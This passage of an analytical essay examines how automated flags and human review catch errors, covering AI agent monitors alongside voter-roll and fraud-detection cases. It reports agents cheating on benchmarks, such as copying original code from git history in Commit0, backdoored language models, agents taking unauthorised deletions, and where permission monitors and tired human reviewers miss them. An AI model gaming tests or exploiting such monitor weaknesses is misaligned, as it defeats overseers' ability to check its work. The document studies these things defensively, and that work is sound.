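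Sommer and Paxson also argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding things that are different. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic. It treats anything missing from its examples as hostile, which works only if the examples cover everything normal. An analyst then has to work out whether the unusual traffic matters. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to look for a narrow, well-understood kind of attack, which amounts to giving the detector a partial description of what to find.

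The behaviour of AI agents probably varies even more than network traffic does, since users can ask them for almost anything. A new programming language, an unfamiliar customer or a badly organised project can lead an agent to take actions that no earlier run contains.

### Hodoscope

Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built, looks for departures but leaves the verdict to a person. It compares groups of runs, such as those of several models on the same test, and shows which kinds of action are more common in one group than in the others. It works in four steps:

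- A language model summarises each action in two short lines, giving what the agent did and its probable purpose. The summary leaves out file and program names, so that similar actions on different projects look alike.
- A second model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, and the tool uses these to place the actions on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
- At each point on the map, the tool estimates the density of each group's actions and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
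- It colours the areas where the difference is positive and suggests an order of review. Actions with a large difference come early, provided they are far from those already on the list.

Like comparing observed data with a known background, this method needs no labelled examples of wrongdoing. But some area of the map will always be positive unless the groups behave identically, because each group's density adds up to 1 over the whole map and the differences therefore add up to zero. A coloured area means only that the groups differ.

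The tool's main discovery was in Commit0, a test that removes the code from a program and asks an agent to rewrite it. One coloured area on the map for MiniMax-M2.5 consisted of actions that searched the program's history. The test's designers had left the original code there, and the agent was copying it. Without the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 tasks. A 12.5-point loss would then be only two tasks, which could be partly chance, but MiniMax-M2.5 would have lost five of its eight successes. It also took nearly four times as long to run when it could no longer copy.

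Zhong and colleagues also used Hodoscope to rediscover two known problems. One was the "git log" exploit on SWE-bench, which accounted for 79 of one model's 4,006 actions. The other was cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. In each of the three investigations, they spent at most ten minutes and inspected at most 12 actions.

They then measured how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, up to and including the first confirmed case of misbehaviour.

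| Test | Hodoscope's order | Same method without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Hodoscope's order reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23, but comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two tests, starting where the model's own actions were most concentrated worked nearly as well. The measurements also assume that the reviewer is already looking at the group that misbehaved and will recognise the misbehaviour on sight. They do not measure how long a reviewer would spend on a group with no misbehaviour.

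Comparing groups would miss misbehaviour that is equally common in all of them, and misbehaviour that happens in a single run may be too rare to form a visible cluster. Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge that a cluster may show only that a model prefers a different way of debugging.

A discovery made this way can be described to another monitor. Zhong and colleagues chose six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench map and added them to the instructions of several language-model monitors. With each monitor's threshold set to flag 5% of honest runs, the examples raised the share of cheating that GPT-4.1 caught from 36% to 44%. But they lowered the share caught by GPT-5.4-mini, a much better monitor without them, from 86% to 58%. The examples may have led it to look for those particular tricks instead of using its broader judgement.

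### Asking why a model gave its answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model produced an output for its usual internal reasons. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, using the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have replaced it with a fake. An analyst would first find the reason behind the prediction in cases where the diamond stayed in the vault, then check whether the same reason explains a new prediction.

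The method could in principle separate harmless novelty from misbehaviour. If a model handles a strange request in its usual way, there is nothing to flag. The method could also catch a model handling an ordinary-looking request in an unusual way, which a monitor that examines only inputs would miss. Christiano hoped it would expose a model that behaved well in training only to avoid correction, because its good behaviour and its later misbehaviour would have different internal causes.

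The proposal requires a precise definition of a "reason", which the Center did not have. A related difficulty, noted in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is that current tools can identify which features are active in a network but not which mechanisms. Researchers have therefore tested measurable substitutes, usually on models they have trained to misbehave on cue.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a question came with one set of names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it came with another, such as Bob. Their detectors learned what the model's internal activity looked like on easy questions with Alice-like names. The researchers then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names. One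 of the better detectors had an average AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked across all the models and tasks.

An earlier version of this test used only two names, Alice and Bob, so a detector could do well by reacting to any name other than Alice, without detecting the faulty reasoning. With more names, detection improved on only one task and was often much worse. Some of the earlier success therefore probably came from reacting to a new but harmless name.

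Keenan, Leckie and Erfani report much stronger results with a different measure in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026). They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects the model's error on a new input, counting the model's own answer as correct. They do the same for a set of trusted examples. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, their errors should rise and fall together. For example, two pictures of aeroplanes might both depend on a part that detects wings. A picture would not depend on that part if the model called it an aeroplane because of a hidden checkerboard pattern. The method flags an input whose errors correlate weakly with those of the trusted examples.

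The researchers tested the method on language models with a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour. In one test, the model turned hostile if the user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. The method had an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.76 for the best of four methods that examine internal activity directly. In a model trained to disguise its internal activity, the method ranked every case correctly, while the best alternative had an AUROC of 0.91.

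On image models, the method's defence rating averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5. But Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest rating. A user could not find that threshold without labelled attacks. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

These results may not apply to large agents whose misbehaviour nobody planted, because the triggers were planted and the largest language model tested had 8 billion parameters. The method also detects images from outside the training data, such as house numbers shown to a model that learned to classify animals and vehicles. Keenan and colleagues count this as a success, although the house numbers are not attacks. A monitor that measures only distance from the trusted examples would flag both the house numbers and the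 backdoor images. When Keenan and colleagues compared many inputs with one another, the two kinds of image formed separate clusters, which could help a person tell them apart.

### The same action, with and without permission

The command "rm -rf node_modules" deletes a whole folder without asking for confirmation, but the folder contains downloaded packages that a programmer can restore from a list kept with the project. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) includes it among 12 harmless commands chosen to look dangerous. Another command, "git reset --hard", can destroy hours of work or nothing, depending on whether the project has unsaved changes. Anthropic now gives its monitor the project's current status before such a command runs.

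Auto mode also checks whether a push of code will go to a public repository, since that may be a leak. But many people publish code on purpose, so a public destination is weak evidence on its own. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million pushes are leaks, and 90% of leaks and 2% of legitimate pushes go to public repositories. The public pushes then include 900 leaks and 19,980 legitimate releases, so only 4% are leaks. If the code came from a private project and the user never mentioned publishing it in 80% of those leaks but only 1% of those releases, 720 leaks and about 200 releases fit that description, and 78% of them are leaks. Most of the evidence is in the code's origin and what the user said, with very little in the command.

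*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that isolates this kind of evidence. Each of its 50 scenarios keeps the action fixed, for example a particular refund, and changes only the record of who has permission. Two versions allow the action and two forbid it, so a monitor that looks only at the action gets half of them wrong. Qwen3Guard, a filter designed to recognise harmful content, allowed all 80 permitted actions in the main test but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Two other models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, made no mistakes. Some current models can therefore apply a permission rule when given both the rule and the evidence, at least in short written scenarios. On a harder set of requests taken from real access-control software, Qwen3.5-27B judged 99% correctly, but GPT-OSS Safeguard wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests.

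Users of coding agents rarely state clearly what they permit. Anthropic tells its monitor to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The monitor should treat "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction to act. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the monitor should block the command, because the job may belong to someone else.

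In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor wrongly judged that the user had consented, as when it treated "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push. It could also treat approval of one action as permission for a later, similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the monitor's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. A better description of dangerous actions would not help with these misses, because the monitor had already identified the danger.

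### When the instructions are ambiguous

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or clean up files and branches. Each request made the user's aim clear but might not specify which items the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change.

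The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised ones, meaning those that went beyond the answer key (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The published rates imply that it missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions and wrongly flagged 22 of 111 authorised ones. It therefore blocked about the same share of unauthorised actions (19.0%) as authorised ones (19.8%), so a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. On Anthropic's own data, however, a dangerous action was about 200 times as likely to be blocked as a harmless one.

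Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17% miss rate. More than half of the actions in their test were unauthorised, and the authorised ones were the same kinds of deletion and restart, so it was hard to tell them apart from the commands. Most ordinary traffic is plainly harmless. In Anthropic's sample, an employee had refused each dangerous action or someone had flagged it later, which suggests that a person could see what was wrong with it. The 81% is a better guide to what happens when someone gives an agent a vague order to delete things on a shared system than to how auto mode performs on an average day.

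A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), explains most of these misses. It ran the same requests through newer versions of three products and recorded 143 unauthorised actions. In 132 of them, the agent broke a rule that was not in the request or in anything else it had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files within a range of ticket numbers. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership.

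Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, and had the monitors judge the same actions again.

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False-flag rate, original request | False-flag rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

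Both errors fell, as expected when evidence improves. The exact rates are uncertain because the samples are small. The Claude Code sample has only 24 unauthorised actions, and its monitor missed 10, 13 and 16 of them on three occasions. The added sentences also came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, unlike most instructions from a busy user.

Facts about the affected items helped only when the monitor was also given the task's limits. Across ten model settings, showing the monitor the results of earlier commands left its miss rate at about 60% on the original requests, which didn't state the limits, but cut it from 9% to 2% when the limits were stated. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague is useful only if the task excludes colleagues' files. A limit based on ownership is also hard to apply to a command that identifies a job only by its number. Monitors given the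 limits missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations without the earlier results and 4% with them.

Using a stronger model as the monitor did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues substituted Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer every time it reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

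### When reviewers disagree

All these error rates depend on someone knowing which actions are legitimate. Turan had three reviewers label 125 actions by an AI agent as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The number of actions each reviewer called safe ranged from 45 to 87.

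The reviewers were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person, so the roles themselves caused some of the disagreement. Turan also chose many of the actions because they were hard to judge. The result shows how much tolerance for risk can affect the labels, but not how often human experts would disagree about ordinary work.

Such differences can greatly change a monitor's measured performance. Suppose a monitor flags exactly the 80 actions that the cautious reviewer did not call safe. Its false-flag rate is zero by that reviewer's labels. The relaxed reviewer considered only 38 actions unsafe, so the monitor wrongly flags at least 42 of the 87 actions that this reviewer called safe, a false-flag rate of at least 48%. Disagreement also limits claims about very low error rates. If reasonable people would disagree about 1% of ordinary actions, a false-flag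 rate of 0.4% depends heavily on who labelled them.

Clear rules seem to remove much of the disagreement. Three security experts, each working alone with the policy and the permission records, labelled all four versions of each of the 50 scenarios that Jing and colleagues wrote. All three agreed on 186 of the 200 versions (kappa 0.91). This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because these experts had only two labels to choose from and judged different material. But the contrast fits the results on ambiguous requests. People and monitors both do better when deciding whether an action breaks a stated rule than when deciding whether it seems risky.

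### When normal behaviour changes

A monitor that flags departures from an AI model's usual behaviour can become out of date as soon as the model is replaced. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of the old model's harmless actions, and the new model runs an extra safety check that the old one never ran. If these checks make up 3% of the new model's harmless actions and the monitor flags every one, the false-flag rate rises from 1% to about 4%, even though the new model is more careful.

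New tasks can also make harmless behaviour look unusual. In one quiz that Johnston and colleagues used, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions that defined normal behaviour and "false" for over 99% of the hard questions in the test. A model that answered the hard questions correctly was therefore giving answers that were rare in the detector's examples of normal behaviour. The researchers had not intended such an extreme shift, but a company could easily cause one by giving its agents harder work.

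Collecting new examples of normal behaviour can help, but somebody has to check that the new model behaved well in them, because any misbehaviour they contain becomes part of what the monitor treats as normal. Keenan and colleagues found that their method's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the backdoor trigger. The method may therefore tolerate occasional contamination, but it would miss misbehaviour that the new model shows in most of its runs. Comparing the new model with an older one, as Hodoscope can, would reveal that misbehaviour along with every harmless change.

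Whether an action is misbehaviour also depends on the task. Searching a program's history for the original code is cheating on the Commit0 benchmark, where the agent is supposed to write the code itself. In ordinary maintenance, searching the history is often the quickest way to find out why a program works as it does, so a monitor that had learned to treat it as cheating would flag good work.

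## How well does review after a flag correct the errors?

In Fellegi and Sunter's theory, a clerk reviews doubtful pairs of records, and the cost rule assumed that the clerk always decides correctly. Evidence from voter rolls, benefit claims and AI agents suggests that real reviewers make many mistakes. Review has worked best when the reviewer checked a record that the flagging rule had not used. It has worked badly when an office treated a person's failure to reply as an answer, or asked someone to approve many routine actions in a row.

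### A clerk who is sometimes wrong

In the pension example, having a perfect clerk check the 680 records in bands A to C, at $15 each, cut the total cost from $50,000 to $25,200. If the clerk instead misjudges 5% of the living pensioners and 5% of the dead ones, about 30 of the 610 living pensioners lose their pensions, at $5,000 each, and the total cost rises to about $179,000. The office would do better to leave the whole file alone. Even if the clerk never overlooked a dead pensioner, review would save money only if fewer than about 1 in 120 living pensioners were wrongly declared dead.

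The limits of the review zone can take such mistakes into account. Let a be the probability that the clerk wrongly confirms a flag on a legitimate record, and b the probability that the clerk wrongly clears an illegitimate one. With R for the price of review, F for the cost of a false flag and M for the cost of a miss, review is the cheapest choice when

(R + aF) / (M(1 − b) + aF) < P < 1 − (R + bM) / (F(1 − a) + bM).

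If a and b are zero, this is the earlier formula. For removal from the payroll it gives:

| Clerk's error rate in each direction | Review zone | Bands worth reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% to 99.7% | A–C |
| 1% | 12% to 99.6% | A–B |
| 5% | 37% to 99.2% | A |

When clerks are less reliable, the lower limit for sending records to review moves most. Nearly all the records near that limit are legitimate, so a careless clerk has many chances to confirm a false flag and few to find a true one. An office with unreliable clerks should therefore send them fewer doubtful cases.

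Studies of record linkage usually treat clerks' verdicts as the truth, as Belin's did, so it is hard to establish how often clerks err. The National Research Council notes that registrars sometimes review matches by hand, and suggests that common names may require information from outside the databases, such as a previous address. A clerk who sees only the fields the program compared has little basis for making a better decision than the program did.

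### Postcards to Wisconsin voters

Election offices often leave the review to the flagged person, who has to respond to a letter to correct any mistake. In October 2017 the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a consortium of states that compares voter rolls with other records, gave Wisconsin a list of 341,855 registered voters who seemed to have moved. The evidence came from driver records, other states' rolls and change-of-address forms. Some of it was misleading, since people may register cars at a business address or a holiday home. Wisconsin sent each voter a postcard. 6,153 people replied that they still lived at the same address, and the state removed the other 335,702 from the rolls.

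Some of those people turned up to vote in February 2018. The state restored 12,133 registrations because it doubted the data, and for the next three elections it printed most of the remaining names in separate poll books. Anyone listed there could vote after signing to confirm their address. Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021), in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, used these books to find out how many of the people listed had never moved. They collected the books from a random sample of precincts, extracted 60,145 registrations and looked them up in the state's voter files from before and after the elections.

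Huber and colleagues estimated that at least 4% of the flagged people in the poll books voted in 2018 at the address that ERIC had marked as out of date. The true share of errors could be higher, because the estimate misses people who had not moved but did not vote. Among flagged people who voted in Wisconsin that year, about 9% used the flagged address. Huber and colleagues think 9% is probably too high for all flagged people, because a vote at an old address is easier to trace than one at a new address.

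The published numbers also give a rough estimate of how well the postcard worked. About 9,700 people in the books voted at the flagged address, 12,133 registrations were restored, and 6,153 people replied to the postcard. If all the restored registrations had been flagged in error, these groups total about 28,000 people who had not moved, or 8% of everyone flagged. Replies to the postcard identified 22% of them. The true success rate was lower, because the 28,000 excludes people who stayed but did not vote.

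An unanswered card was very weak evidence that someone had moved. If 22% of the people who stayed replied and nobody who had moved did, movers were only about 1.3 times as likely as stayers not to reply. Among the people who did not reply, 6.5% were known to have stayed. Huber and colleagues point out that the post office returned 83,743 of the cards as undeliverable, which is stronger evidence of a move than an unanswered card. They suggest that officials treat the two groups differently.

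The errors affected minority voters more. Huber and colleagues, who had to predict each person's race, estimate that 2.7% of white people in the books voted at the flagged address, compared with 6.5% of minority registrants. Differences in turnout do not explain the gap. Among those who voted under their original registration, about 10% of white voters and more than 21% of Black voters did so at the flagged address. The researchers had expected flats and crowded households to explain much of the gap, because their addresses and residents are easier to confuse, but adjusting for these made little difference. They suspect that minority voters move more often, which makes it harder to tell which address is current, but they had no data on past moves. Comparing people within the same municipality reduced the gap by about a third.

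Huber and colleagues still defend the use of ERIC, because a large majority of the people it flagged had moved. They recommend several attempts at contact and an easy way to correct errors at the polls. Wisconsin had both the special poll books and registration on election day, so a false flag did a voter less harm there than it would in a state where registration closes weeks before the election.

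### Voters flagged as noncitizens

The Department of Homeland Security program mentioned earlier, in which 22% of the people flagged were citizens, is called Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements, or SAVE. Benefit agencies have used it since 1987. Friedman and Orey (2026), in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*, explain that election offices rarely used it, because each search cost money, covered one person and required an immigration number that they seldom have. In 2025 the department made searches free, allowed offices to upload thousands of names at once and added Social Security and passport records.

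The program first looks up a voter's citizenship in Social Security data, which may be out of date because many immigrants receive a Social Security number long before they become citizens. It then searches other databases but cannot always find the person in them, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026). As in the identity check for new voters, a missed match puts an honest person under suspicion.

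By February 2026, seven states with about 35 million registered voters had reported results. The program had flagged roughly 4,200 people, or 0.01%. Texas checked its whole roll of more than 18 million and sent its counties 2,724 names in October 2025. Counties had to write to each voter, and the Texas Secretary of State announced that counties would cancel the registration of anyone who did not respond within 30 days. Missouri checked about 6,000 voters it already had reason to doubt. It told counties to bar the flagged voters from voting while the state verified the results.

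Many of the flags were wrong:

| County | Flagged | Later identified as citizens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travis, Texas | 97 | 11 | 11% |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Potter, Texas | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |

The Missouri figures are counts of the names that disappeared when the state issued a corrected list in January 2026. The Texas figure measures something different. Across 97 Texas counties that had done some checking, a little over 5% of the flagged voters had turned out to be citizens. A low share may mean that the flags were accurate or that few citizens had yet proved their citizenship. The counties were also not randomly selected, and small counties can produce extreme shares by chance.

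In Denton County, 12 of the 84 flagged voters proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not, and election staff had registered them by mistake. The other 58 cases remained unresolved. If half of the citizens on the list sent proof, another 12 citizens were among the 58. If citizens answered as rarely as the Wisconsin voters who had not moved, more than 40 of the 58 were citizens. A letter that threatens cancellation may get more replies than a postcard, but it also asks for a document that people may not have on hand. The county's elections administrator removed everyone who missed the deadline, despite suspecting that most of the flagged voters were citizens.

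Checking another record was more informative than waiting for an answer. Texas's Department of Public Safety keeps copies of the passports and birth certificates that people show when they register to vote while getting a driver's licence. Travis and Potter counties used those files to identify citizens among their flagged voters. The state sent out the names without consulting the files. About six months later, in May 2026, it asked the department to check the full list, and it received the results in June. The Texas Tribune later reported that the state then told counties to reinstate voters whose citizenship the files confirmed, but that neither the state nor the counties could say how many citizens had lost their registrations. In Boone County, Missouri, the clerk needed only the original paperwork. The form for the second person on the list was initialled by a member of the clerk's staff,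 who had registered the man at his naturalisation ceremony.

Brian Broderick, who leads the division that oversees SAVE, said states decide what to do when the system cannot verify someone's citizenship. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said no system is completely accurate, but conceded it was a "good point" to ask whether the state should have verified the results before barring voters. Jane Nelson, then the Texas secretary of state, questioned the data in an April 2026 letter reported by The Texas Tribune, but called the program critically important. Texas's elections director said most of the program's results matched the state's own records.

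The Bipartisan Policy Center, a research group in Washington, studied four jurisdictions and similarly concluded that the program does poorly as the only check of citizenship but is useful as a first screen, according to Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*. The Supreme Court let states resume using the expanded program in September 2026. Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal*, argues that this might be a small win for the accuracy of voter rolls.

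The argument for a first screen is reasonable, but only if a second check comes before any penalty. Missouri suspended voters before checking, and Texas let a voter's failure to respond decide cases that nobody had investigated. A mistaken flag can also have consequences beyond the voter roll. Broderick said that Homeland Security receives the names of flagged voters for possible criminal investigation.

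The federal agency offers a manual check. Before the overhaul, its agreements required election offices to request one whenever the first search identified someone as a noncitizen, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the accuracy rate the agency gives Congress had fallen from 99% to 98%. This rate describes the manual checks, not the automated flags, so it does not conflict with the finding that a fifth of flagged people were citizens. But staff can only check the records they can find, and a federal official said in correspondence with Missouri that some of the most accurate citizenship data could be searched only with an immigration number, which the agency could not always locate.

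Some flags needed no correction to the voter roll because the person flagged was never on it. Homeland Security reported about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia, but Groves (2026) found that most were applicants whose registrations were still pending (*Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*).

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan removed human review from many of its unemployment cases in October 2013, when the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that could find claimants guilty of fraud on its own. If a claimant's account of their earnings differed from an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who did not answer within ten days could face a finding of fraud and a penalty of four times the disputed benefits. Many never saw the questions because the agency had posted them to online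 accounts they no longer used.

The state stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and later re-examined them. Of about 40,000 findings that the system had made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of about 22,600 in which staff had taken some part.

Human involvement may have prevented many errors, but the comparison does not prove it, since the cases that reached staff may have differed from the rest. The second figure also shows that a person's involvement does not ensure effective review. Nearly half of those accusations were false, even though an agency could have truthfully said that a person had taken part in each case.

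### People approving an agent's commands

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked its user to approve most consequential commands. To compare this arrangement with its monitor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor in 2026 to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

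The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the monitor blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the monitor allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person who reviewed everything the monitor allowed would have added very little. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 (5%) commands that the monitor missed.

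Sending the monitor's flags to such a person for a final decision would have been worse. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the monitor blocked, so the combined system would have stopped only 137 of the 1,053, or 13%. However, the testers had no warning, and people would probably read a request more carefully if it came with one. The experiment therefore measures how well people review every command, and only indirectly how well they would review flagged ones.

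Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated, stopping about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but part of the decline may arise because testers who approve everything without reading get through more requests, and so account for more of the later decisions.

The study has other limits. Anthropic makes the monitor and wanted to make it the default. The testers had no project to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer protecting a company's database. The commands were clearly dangerous and Anthropic gave no false-flag rate, so the comparison leaves out any harmless work that the monitor would have blocked. None of these limits seems large enough to explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%, but the figures should not be taken as rates for ordinary work.

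Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment but weaker. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic considers a sign that many approve by reflex. But careful reviewers would also approve most requests if few were dangerous. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

In June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If an office's reviewers respond to tedious work by dropping the review, the formal rule is a poor guide to how many cases anyone examines.

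Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### When more review lets more harm through

If reviewers get worse as cases accumulate, lowering the threshold for review makes them less likely to notice a dangerous case, because it sends them more harmless ones. Turan simulated this effect, adapting earlier research on how computer systems should share decisions with people who tire.

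In the simulation, a language model scores the risk of the 125 actions from Turan's test of reviewer agreement. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to one reviewer. The reviewer is perfect for the first C cases. After that, the probability of catching a dangerous action at the nth review is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)).

If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the threshold and calculated how many dangerous actions got through, either because the model let them run or because the tired reviewer approved them.

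| Reviews before fatigue begins | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best threshold | Dangerous actions that get through at that threshold | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For each capacity, sending everything to the reviewer let more harm through than sending about two thirds of the actions.

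This is a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. The best threshold also depends on the 125 actions, two thirds of which Turan labeled dangerous. In ordinary use nearly all actions are harmless, so the best share to review would be much smaller.

A made-up example with a more realistic mix shows why. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a monitor ranks all the actions by how suspicious they look. One reviewer with a capacity of 25 sees the flagged actions in random order and tires in the way Turan assumed.

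| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching one | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 65 | 8 | 75% | 6.0 |
| 200 | 9 | 38% | 3.4 |

When the list grows from 25 actions to 65, the reviewer sees two more dangerous actions but doesn't catch any more. At 200 actions, the number caught falls by nearly half.

The number of dangerous actions caught is the number in the queue multiplied by the reviewer's average reliability. Extra review therefore helps only if the number in the queue grows by a larger factor than reliability falls. The reliability of Anthropic's testers fell by a factor of more than three, though it started far below the perfect reliability that Turan assumed. If a real reviewer's average dropped from 17% to 5%, the longer queue would have to contain over three times as many dangerous actions for the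 reviewer to catch the same number. It is unlikely to contain that many, because a monitor that ranks actions well has already put most of the dangerous ones near the top.

Under the cost rule, fatigue makes a review cost more than the clerk's wages. Suppose the clerk in the pension file is otherwise perfect but tires according to Turan's curve. Adding one record at the point where fatigue begins pushes each of the next 40 records one place down the queue, which makes the clerk 2 percentage points less likely to recognise each dead pensioner among them. In bands A to C about one record in ten belongs to a dead pensioner, so those 40 records include about four. The extra record therefore causes 0.08 additional misses, which cost $40 at $500 each. Adding the $15 check brings the effective cost of the review to $55, which raises the lower limit of the review zone from 3% to 11% and excludes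 band C.

Tired clerks make more mistakes, so a record that deserves review on a quiet day may not deserve it on a busy one. More clerks or shorter shifts would make more cases worth reviewing, and putting the most suspicious cases first would let the clerk see them before getting tired. A second automated check can also help by shortening the queue, provided that it makes fewer mistakes than the tired clerk would.

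Anthropic advises letting the monitor decide ordinary commands but having a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. This would suit reviewers who pay attention to a few important decisions but neglect a long series of small ones. The experiment did not test whether people read high-stakes requests more carefully. There is indirect evidence that they might, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval and only 3% of its requests to run a command. But a user can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference does not establish that they would notice a dangerous plan.
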